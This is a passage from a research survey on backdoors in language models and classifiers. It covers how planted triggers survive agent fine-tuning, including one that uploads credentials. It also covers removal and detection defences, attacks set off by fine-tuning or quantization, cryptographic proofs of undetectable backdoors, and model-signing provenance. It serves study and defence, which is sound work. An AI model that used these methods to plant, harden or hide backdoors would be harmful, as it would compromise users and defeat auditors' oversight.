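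*Sleeper Agents* showed that backdoors can survive safety training, but not that they usually do. Matsuoka writes that hidden behaviour of this kind can "survive some later tuning". Later experiments have measured how much of it survives particular kinds of training, including training that turns a general model into an agent.

### Agents that receive further training

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a short comment in code that the agent reads, and the payload was a command that uploaded a file of credentials. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first with 3,000 updates on records of successful software tasks and then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks. They repeated the experiment with a version of the backdoor that the attacker had trained further before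 release to make it last.

| Model | Backdoor as planted | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Reinforced backdoor, after fine-tuning | Reinforced backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor far more here than in Khilar's experiment. One likely reason is that it lasted longer, since one epoch of Khilar's capital-city questions comes to a few hundred updates at most. The models, tasks and payloads also differed, so the cause is uncertain. More fine-tuning on the same data further weakened the 7B model's backdoor but did not eliminate it.

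The remaining success rates are high enough to be dangerous because an attacker can put the trigger in many files. If each attempt independently succeeds 7% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. At 20% per attempt, it is about 89%.

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the rates, probably because it can only discourage actions that the model takes during training. The models never issued the malicious command in 100 test cases without the trigger, at any stage of reinforcement learning that Zhan and colleagues checked. The reward also depended only on the code the agent produced, so uploading the credentials would not have directly reduced it. *Malice in Agentland*, a 2025 study of web and customer-service agents that Zhan and colleagues cite, also found that this kind of training left attack success essentially unchanged.

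When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the success rate in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 test cases, a rise of this size could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether it would happen again.

The reinforced backdoor is more worrying. The attacker strengthened it and reduced the conflict between its gradient and that of clean training, using similar tasks but none of the developer's data. The final 7B agents solved 9% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark whether or not the attacker had reinforced the backdoor, so a developer could not have detected the reinforcement from their scores. The evidence from the 30B model is weaker because it solved 33.7% of the benchmark tasks before the attack but only 5% to 7% once it had a backdoor, and a developer would probably notice such a poor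 model.

### Targeted removal with a dummy backdoor

A defender who can't train on the real trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train that one away. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, do this in the hope that the two backdoors share internal machinery. To check, they measured how a trigger changes the model's activations. For a trigger t at layer ℓ, they averaged

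h(x with t) − h(x)

over 50 prompts x, where h is the activation at that layer. They then compared the average changes for different triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types still scored 0.6 to 0.8. All of these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, so some of the similarity may simply reflect similar answers.

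Removal takes two rounds of fine-tuning. The first teaches the model to comply with harmful requests when they contain the dummy trigger, and the second teaches it to refuse those same requests. Iwahana and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The unknown triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean writing style and a particular sentence structure. The table compares this method with other defences by the share of triggered harmful requests that the Llama model did not refuse.

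| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals only | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Pruning half of the adapter's weights | 74.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| Quantizing to 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

Fine-tuning on refusals is a good comparison because it also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but without planting a dummy backdoor first. The comparison shows that the dummy clearly helps. Results for Qwen and Mistral were similar, with at most 3% of triggered requests getting through. However, the method lowered Mistral's helpfulness score from about 4.6 out of 10 to between 4.0 and 4.2, while the Llama model's score rose slightly.

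The main limitation is that the defender has to know what the attacker's backdoor does. In another test, a dummy that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. A defender could plant several dummies for different kinds of harm, but this would take more computing and might damage the model. Iwahana and colleagues did not test backdoors designed to work differently from the dummy a defender would likely plant.

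### Searching inside the network

Latent adversarial training is another way to deal with an unknown trigger. Ordinary adversarial training looks for prompts that make a model misbehave, whereas the latent version looks for changes to the activations that do so, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Because any trigger has to act through the activations, this could in principle cover triggers that nobody would think of typing.

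BEEAR, one of the defences in the table, works this way. It cut the success rate for the random string to 8.1%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59, which would make the model nearly useless. Against the Shakespearean style, it reduced helpfulness less but also removed less of the backdoor. These numbers come from the developers of a competing method and cover only one model, so they may understate how well BEEAR can work.

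A defender can also try to find the neurons that a backdoor needs and switch them off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a triggered harmful request looks much like a harmless one inside a backdoored model. Its tool, DeCNIP, therefore searches for tokens that act like a trigger by making harmful prompts resemble harmless ones. It then prunes the neurons most closely tied to this effect, about 0.1% of the total. Across six open models, DeCNIP reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, while the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance.

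A relative reduction of 95% would reduce a success rate of 60% to 3%. DeCNIP's developers ran preliminary tests on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using fixed trigger words and backdoors that made the models answer harmful requests. DeCNIP's search depends on harmful prompts, so it is uncertain whether it would find a backdoor that adds a tool call to a harmless task.

Finding weights connected with a trigger also doesn't guarantee that changing them will help. When Khilar restored all the weights that the detection method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A more specific edit, which stops the early layers from responding to the recovered trigger token, cut the backdoor's average success rate in the 17 models from 100% to 14%. But in a separate comparison on six models, deleting that token from the prompt worked slightly better than the edit, leaving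 a success rate of 5% instead of 10%. Both methods require the defender to find the trigger first.

### Diluting the backdoor

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger or the neurons involved. It trains a clean model on a small set of trusted examples, less than 10% of the original training data, then merges that model's weights with the suspect model's, in the simplest case by averaging them. This is meant to preserve the ordinary skills that both models have while making the backdoor, which only the suspect model has, too weak to work. Lethe also adds short explanations of the important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger.

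Chen and colleagues tested the defence Lethe on GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1 against eight attacks, including some that edit weights directly, some that need several triggers at once and some triggered by a topic or style. Lethe reduced attack success by 98% in the best case and performed better overall than eight other defences.

The method assumes that a customer gave an outside company the original model and the training data, and got back a backdoored model. This customer still has a clean copy of the original model and clean examples of the task. Someone who downloads a finished model from a hub may have neither, particularly if the publisher is also the only source of the base model. If a trustworthy base model exists, an obvious alternative is to discard the suspect model and fine-tune the base model directly.

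### When changing the weights activates the behaviour

Some attacks rely on the user to fine-tune the model. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models that behave normally when downloaded but misbehave after the user fine-tunes them on harmless data. To prepare such a model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a short round of fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the bad behaviour appears after it. The training also penalises bad behaviour in the model before this fine-tuning.

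One version of the attack removed a model's safeguards when the model was fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, the compromised Llama-3.2-3B model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, slightly less than the original model. After fine-tuning on one of four ordinary datasets, it complied with 55.5% to 94.7%, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning on the same data also weakened the original model's safeguards, but that model complied with only 11.0% to 42.7%. Another version of the attack made Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, mention a fast-food brand in 44% to 65% of its answers after fine-tuning on three of the datasets, but in only 0.6% after fine-tuning on the fourth.

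Tests by Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends on how the user fine-tunes the model, although they call it remarkably robust to the user's choices. After full fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave the brand name in 13% to 44% of answers, depending on the dataset. With a LoRA adapter, which many users train instead, the range was 0.2% to 9%. Some other learning rates and training algorithms also nearly stopped the attack. All the models tested had at most 3 billion parameters, because preparing the attack involves simulating fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computation.

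Quantization can activate hidden behaviour in a similar way. Gloaguen and colleagues cite two such attacks by Egashira and colleagues, one aimed at the GGUF format. These attacks are possible because many different weights round to the same value. If a program rounds to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can therefore adjust a harmful model's full-precision weights so that the published model behaves well, without changing the values they round to. The harmful behaviour returns when a volunteer makes the smaller, quantized copy, even if the volunteer is honest.

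A safety test of the original download is weak evidence that these attacks are absent, so users need to test the exact version they will run. In the fine-tuning attack, the bad behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest trying to trigger it by quantizing the model or adding noise to its weights, which take less compute than fine-tuning. These tests work best when the triggered behaviour appears on ordinary prompts. Gloaguen and colleagues also built a variant that needed both fine-tuning and a keyword in the prompt, which a tester could still miss.

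### Distillation and training from scratch

In distillation, a new "student" model learns from the suspect model's answers to a large set of prompts. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, few of the answers should contain the payload. At the rates measured for the SilentCall models, 10,000 answers to ordinary requests would include about 30 to 60 malicious uploads, far fewer than it took to plant the backdoor. A defender who noticed the uploads could also delete them from the training data.

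But the defender has to avoid the trigger without knowing what it is. If a developer had distilled a SilentCall model this year with the real date in every prompt, they would have activated the backdoor each time and copied the malicious behaviour into almost every training example.

The student's starting weights also matter. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a clean Llama model into a compromised one. This activated the hidden behaviour, and the student mentioned the brand in 7% to 17% of its answers on average. A defender therefore needs a student with trustworthy weights or has to start from random ones, which takes much more data and computing.

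Training from scratch discards any backdoor stored in the old weights, but few users can afford to do this for a large model. It also doesn't help if the training data is poisoned, so reusing the publisher's data may reproduce the backdoor.

Even clean data and new weights don't remove a backdoor built into the architecture. Suppose the model's output is

f(x; w) + b(x),

where w stands for the trainable weights and b is a planted path with no trainable weights, whose output is zero unless the trigger is present. On clean data b(x) = 0, so the errors and gradients are exactly what they would be without the planted path. Training then produces a good set of weights w and leaves b untouched. When the trigger appears, b changes the output whatever the value of w. The defender has to replace the code that defines the architecture, preferably with a standard implementation from a trusted source.

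### Measuring removal without the trigger

Researchers can measure a drop in attack success from 84% to 1% because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. An auditor with a downloaded model doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure attack success before or after retraining. Testing on ordinary prompts doesn't reveal whether the backdoor is gone, because the model behaves well on them either way.

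A removal method's published success rate therefore describes how it performed on other people's backdoors. Even when the trigger is known, a test may be too small to show that the backdoor is gone. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 triggered requests, and in two of the three Mistral tests none succeeded after the dummy treatment. The backdoor's true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

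An auditor could plant a backdoor with a known trigger and check whether retraining removes it. This would at least expose a retraining procedure too weak to remove even the planted backdoor. But removing the planted backdoor would not show that retraining had also removed an unknown one, as the failed test with the insulting dummy illustrates.

The TrojAI programme added removal to its goals in 2022. In the final report, Reese and colleagues say that removing a known backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. The methods they tried could reduce the threat, but a defender could not be certain that the model was clean afterwards.

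Auditors should also keep an untouched copy of the download and scan it before retraining. Retraining may leave the backdoor working but weaken the clues that a scanner such as Microsoft's relies on.

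## Are some backdoors impossible to detect in principle?

Khilar's method found triggers until an attacker trained models to evade it. A defender could respond with a better method, and the attacker could adapt again. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors evade every detector that runs in a reasonable time.

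The paper's example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells applicants instructions for changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model approves the loan. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares a model made by an honest developer, who runs a training procedure called Train, with one made by an attacker, who runs a different procedure called Backdoor. Backdoor also produces a secret key. With this key, the attacker can run a program called Activate to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets a different answer from the model.

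An auditor receives a model without knowing which procedure made it, and runs a test A that outputs 1 if the model looks suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n),

where h̃ comes from Backdoor and h from Train. The number n is a security parameter, which works like the length of a key. The bound negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power, and an efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A test that flags 5% of honest models will therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones. This holds even if the auditor knows the attacker's whole method, as long as the key stays secret.

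The strength of an undetectability guarantee depends on what the auditor can see. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its answers, while one with white-box access also has the architecture and all the weights. Anyone who downloads a model has white-box access, so they may find a backdoor that black-box tests cannot detect.

### A backdoor that checks signatures

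Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simple backdoor with a password of n bits. The model checks whether certain features of the input match the password and changes its answer if they do. An ordinary input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone who reads the network can find the password and use it.

Digital signatures solve this problem for the attacker. In a signature scheme, the owner signs messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. Having the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature. The attacker puts only the public key in the model.

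The construction divides the input into three parts: the main content w, a single bit y and a block σ that is long enough to hold a signature. If h is the original model, the backdoored model gives

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y),

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To force an answer, the attacker sets y to 0 for +1 or 1 for −1, signs the pair (w, y) with the private key and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is the length of the signature. In a photograph, for example, the attacker could put these bits in the lowest-order digits of some pixels, where nobody would notice the change.

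The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and finding such an input without the private key amounts to forging a signature. No efficient black-box test can therefore tell the models apart. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

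Reading the weights doesn't help an auditor find a trigger either, so every practical trigger search would fail. Even someone who has watched the attacker use the backdoor many times can't create a new triggered input. But an auditor with the weights may notice the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide. An image classifier has no obvious need for such a part, so finding one would be a good reason to reject the model.

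### Further training and added noise

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that a user usually couldn't break the signature check just by training the model further. The check fails on every ordinary input, so its output stays constant. In most natural designs, the gradients for its weights are therefore zero, and training doesn't change them.

They also prove a more general theorem. Any network of threshold units can be converted into one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent cannot change. The new network consists of three copies of the original side by side, plus an output unit that takes a majority vote. Changing a single weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The gradient of the output with respect to every weight is therefore exactly zero, as is the gradient of any loss computed from that output.

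A user who tried to fine-tune the network would notice that it never learned anything, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Weight decay, a common part of training, would also still change the weights because it shrinks them directly. The signature check is the more realistic danger because the rest of the model can keep learning. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether backdoors that white-box tests cannot detect can also survive further training.

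Adding noise to a model's inputs can sometimes neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. The user runs the model on several slightly altered copies of each input and averages the results, so a small change to the input no longer has a large effect. This requires knowing roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who expects the noise can make larger changes, and the noise needed to stop those might make the model useless.

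### Hiding from someone with all the weights

For white-box access, Goldwasser and colleagues have results for two kinds of network, both with one hidden layer of random weights. The main one uses random Fourier features, a method from 2007 for making simple classifiers more powerful. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g is a vector of random numbers and b is a random shift. Training adjusts only the final layer, which takes a weighted sum of these values and answers according to its sign.

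The attacker chooses a secret vector s and draws every g so that g·s is very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5. Adding s to an input then gives

cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2π(g·s)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b)).

When g·s = 2.5, the added term is 5π, and shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign. Every hidden unit therefore changes sign, and so do the weighted sum and the answer. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in the honest procedure.

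To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to tell the attacker's vectors from ordinary random ones. The attacker's vectors lie in thin parallel bands, but the bands are visible only along the direction of s. Telling the two kinds of vectors apart is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers assume these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers.

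The other network uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Its backdoor relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction that involves only a few coordinates and in which random data vary slightly more than in other directions.

The random-Fourier backdoor is easy to build. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, programmed it using only two standard numerical libraries for Python. Their statistical tests found no difference between the weights and outputs of backdoored and clean models. The tests do not establish that the implementation is secure, since Collins and colleagues didn't reproduce the proof of hardness and a more specialised test might find a difference.

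The backdoor is also less useful to its owner than it appears. The trigger always adds the same vector, so anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that outsiders can efficiently outperform the owner at fooling the model, even without the key.

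### Extensions to larger networks

Neither of these networks resembles the models that people download today. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to networks trained by any method. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Someone with all the weights can't detect the resulting backdoor, and watching its owner use it doesn't help anyone else use it.

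But the proof compares the backdoored model with an honest model that its developer has also obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that companies might obfuscate models to protect trade secrets, but the known methods are far too inefficient to use in practice. An auditor could reasonably reject an obfuscated model from an unknown publisher. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the attack to language models by hiding the signal in the wording of a text, which requires a suitable method for concealing messages in text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

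In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) attacked ordinary pretrained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers. The attacker picks a faint pattern as the trigger and slightly changes some weights in the fully connected layers along secret directions that involve few coordinates. These changes carry the signal from the trigger to a class of the attacker's choice. The attacker then adds random noise to the same weights to hide the changes.

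On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, between 93.5% and 99.6% of triggered images were classified as the attacker's chosen class, depending on the model. Across three datasets, accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 to 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor only in some cases.

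An auditor might be able to reject the model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. The proof shows that telling the backdoored model from the same model with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA. But honest publishers don't normally add such noise, and an auditor with the original weights would see it immediately. An 8-point drop in accuracy would also look odd in a supposed copy of a well-known classifier.

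### A backdoor that survives unlimited computing power

All the guarantees above assume that the auditor has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues removed this assumption in July 2026 for a class of deep networks. In this class, the first layer must compress n inputs into m numbers using fixed random weights, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

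The attacker changes only how the first layer's random weights are generated. If that layer compresses n inputs into m numbers, no test can have an advantage above about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, however long it runs. For 10,000 inputs and 100 numbers, this is roughly 0.1, so a test that flags 5% of clean models might flag up to 15% of backdoored ones. The bound covers more powerful auditors than the 2022 definition but allows them a larger advantage.

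The owner's secret is a vector z. For any permitted input x, the model gives almost the same output for x and x + z, and such a pair is called a collision. A collision could cause a security system to miss something or raise a false alarm, but it doesn't let the owner choose the model's output. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, the outputs in the owner's collisions are far closer together than in any collision an outsider could efficiently find. An honest developer could use the same secret to prove that they trained the model.

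Even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't detect the backdoor. Such an auditor could find z by trying every possibility, but honest networks of this type also contain close collisions, so finding one doesn't show that anyone planted it.

The constructions differ in what they give their owners.

| Construction | Models covered | What the auditor may have | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
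| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Queries only | Choose the answer by changing part of the input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | All weights | Reverse the answer with a small change |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, if honest ones are obfuscated too | All weights | Choose the answer with a small change |
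| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with added noise | All weights | Send triggered images to one chosen class |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Some deep networks with a random first layer | All weights and unlimited computing power | Produce collisions |

Most of these methods fool a classifier, and none of the five has produced an agent that, like the SilentCall models, runs an attacker's command. The closest work on language models is a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, which builds cryptographic circuits into a transformer's weights so that nobody without the secret can elicit the hidden behaviour.

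### Backdoors that training must learn

All of these attackers construct the weights or control the random numbers used to produce them. Researchers have mostly planted backdoors in language models by training the models on poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference matters because a model can acquire a backdoor from examples only if the trigger rule is learnable.

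Let V be the trigger rule, so that V(x) = 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker labels a set S of inputs according to V and trains a model on them, and that V affects the training only through these labels. Let B(M, x) be 1 if the backdoor in model M fires on input x. Then the function

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

predicts V(x). If the finished backdoor misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs, the prediction is wrong at most max(ε₀, ε₁) of the time. In other words, the attacker's training procedure is itself a way to learn the trigger rule from examples.

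A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't plant it with this procedure either. Adding a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows results with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

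| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on the training examples for the hard rule, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers were sentence structures, writing styles and patterns of words. The defender's accuracy was always within two percentage points of the attacker's.

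The argument is sound, but it assumes that the defender has many examples labelled as triggered or not, and someone who has just downloaded a model usually has none. Recovering a trigger rule from examples is also a different task from finding out whether a model has a backdoor.

Kaneko tested one way to obtain examples, using an existing search method to propose likely triggers and the model's own responses to label them. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search used the backdoor's fixed response as its target, so the defender had to already know what the backdoor did.

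Khilar sees the recovery of triggers from ordinary poisoned models as a practical example of Kaneko's claim. An attacker later defeated Khilar's method, but this doesn't contradict the claim, because the attacker also built the trigger into the training objective. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover attacks that do this, change the weights directly, or use poisoned inputs optimised to carry a secret.

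The theorem is therefore most relevant when an honest publisher has trained on poisoned data. A hostile publisher does not need to teach the model a rule from examples, because it can edit the weights directly, as Zeng and colleagues did. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such routes to make its trigger cryptographically hard to recover.

### What a defender can achieve at best

Learning theory also gives limits that don't depend on a particular backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who checks one input at a time instead of judging the whole model. They describe this as a game:

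1. The attacker chooses an honest function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input, x\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a function f\* that differs from f on x\* but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

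max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If VC is 1 million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defender fails about once in 1,000 games, up to that constant. For large language models, VC is so large that the formula promises little unless the backdoor is extremely rare.

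The defender can reach this limit by training new models on small samples of the suspect function's outputs. Most samples will miss the few inputs that the attacker changed, so a majority vote of the new models predicts the honest function's output. If the vote differs from the suspect function's output on the input in question, the defender rejects that input.

This takes too long in general, but it is efficient for classes of functions that can be learned efficiently. Small decision trees with uniformly random inputs allow an even faster defence. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a long path through the tree, so the defender only has to check the length of the input's path. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence for programs in general does appreciably better than guessing.

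All these results assume that the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues make this assumption because an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily make a backdoor undetectable. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the favourable results may not apply to them.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, instead ask whether a detector can tell that someone poisoned a model's training data. Suppose the training set has N examples and a share γ of them is poisoned. If clean and poisoned models are equally likely, the detector's error rate is at least

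1/2 − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, P_b),

where TV measures how different the clean and poisoned data are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With 250 poisoned examples and a difference of 0.001, the error rate is at least 37.5%, even if the detector knows both distributions and has the training data. With a difference of 0.004 or more, the formula no longer rules out perfect detection.

A detector that doesn't know what poisoned data look like faces a much harder problem. Pichler and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, no such detector is guaranteed to do better than guessing on every attack. Limiting the examples to a finite number doesn't help much. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, if clean and poisoned data may overlap by 1%, guaranteeing an error rate of 10% would require more than 10⁹⁰⁰ training images.

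This theorem is weaker than the results of Goldwasser and colleagues in one important respect. It shows that every detector has some attack that defeats it, but a different detector might catch that attack, so a detector can still work if its designers make correct assumptions about the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues construct individual backdoors that defeat every efficient detector, including those designed specifically to find them.

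## What can signatures, training records and runtime checks add?

Some backdoors evade every practical test of the weights, so inspection can't always show that an artefact is safe. A defender can still check where the artefact came from and limit what it does in use. In the TrojAI programme's final report, Reese and colleagues say that no single safeguard is enough, and recommend combining checks on a model's origin with runtime filtering and continuous monitoring.

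### What a signature proves

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and no published method can find a second file with the same hash in a realistic time. A user who knows the right hash can therefore confirm that a download is an exact copy of the original. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted next to it.

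A digital signature deals with this problem, because the attacker can't forge one without the publisher's private key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing whole models. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. A single signature can therefore cover the weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template.

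If everything matches, the user has the exact bytes that the key's owner signed. Holmes points out that this check would expose a tokenizer altered after signing. It would also expose a replaced chat template or a weight file swapped during the download. A thief who stole only the publisher's hub password could not sign a malicious replacement, provided the publisher kept the key elsewhere.

An attacker can publish an altered copy of a model under another name and sign it with a different key, and that signature will also be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore advises users to decide first which identities they trust. It also recommends checking the signature both after the download and just before loading, since someone could change the files in between.

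Private keys can leak, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes certificates that last only long enough to sign one model. A public log records every signature, so a company can notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

### Valid signatures on malicious files

A signature ties a model to an identity, so users can stop trusting that identity if the model turns out to be malicious. This deters a well-known company, but not someone who can create a new account in a minute. A signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, since a malicious publisher could sign a model like SilentCall. Even an honest publisher could unknowingly train on poisoned data and sign the result.

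An attacker can also get a valid signature by breaking into the process that produces it. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for records of how software was built, describes a May 2026 attack in which attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The TanStack files carried valid signed records that correctly named the source repository and build process, because the attackers had run their own code inside the real build and taken its signing credentials from memory.

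A user who checked that the files came from the expected builder would have accepted them. SLSA argues that stricter isolation between builds would have stopped this attack. It also notes that the two builds that released the malicious files had failed, so an alert on releases from failed builds would have revealed the problem within minutes.

### Who signs models

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the signing standard, has worked with Google's Kaggle hub on an experiment to make signing easier for people who upload models. Hugging Face lets publishers sign individual changes to a repository to prove who made them, as its *Signing commits with GPG* explains.

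Nobody seems to have counted how many public models carry a signature. Holmes considers the signing tools ready for production but says adoption is inconsistent. Because many honest publishers don't sign, a missing signature is weak evidence of tampering. An organisation can still require signatures for its own systems. Holmes describes a tool that stops a model from starting on a company's servers if verification fails.

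### The copy that people run

Many people run a quantized copy made by a volunteer, which the original developer's signature doesn't cover. The volunteer could sign the copy, but this wouldn't show that it was made from the developer's weights. Someone has to repeat the quantization and compare the hashes to establish that.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could do this from the published information. None recorded all the necessary details, although the source weights and any calibration data appeared to be available for up to 148 of them. Only 19 model pages named the version of the quantization software, and none fully described how the publisher had compiled it.

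The compiler matters because quantization involves many close rounding decisions. Some processors can multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. The slight differences in the results can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and therefore the bytes in the file. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting made the results match on the two kinds of processor they tested, with almost no effect on the model's quality.

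Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. The published instructions were enough for only one file. When they also supplied the compiler setting and the precision used for each array, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on a standard PC processor. Exact checking of quantized copies therefore looks possible if publishers record a few more details.

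Accepting a close match instead of an exact one would be risky. Liu and Tsai built a statistical test to separate harmless rounding differences from tampering, but a targeted change to the weights that represent particular tokens got past it. Even an exact match shows only that the volunteer quantized the source weights faithfully. If the source weights contain a backdoor, or an attacker has prepared them to misbehave after quantization, an honest volunteer will reproduce the problem.

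### Inventories and training records

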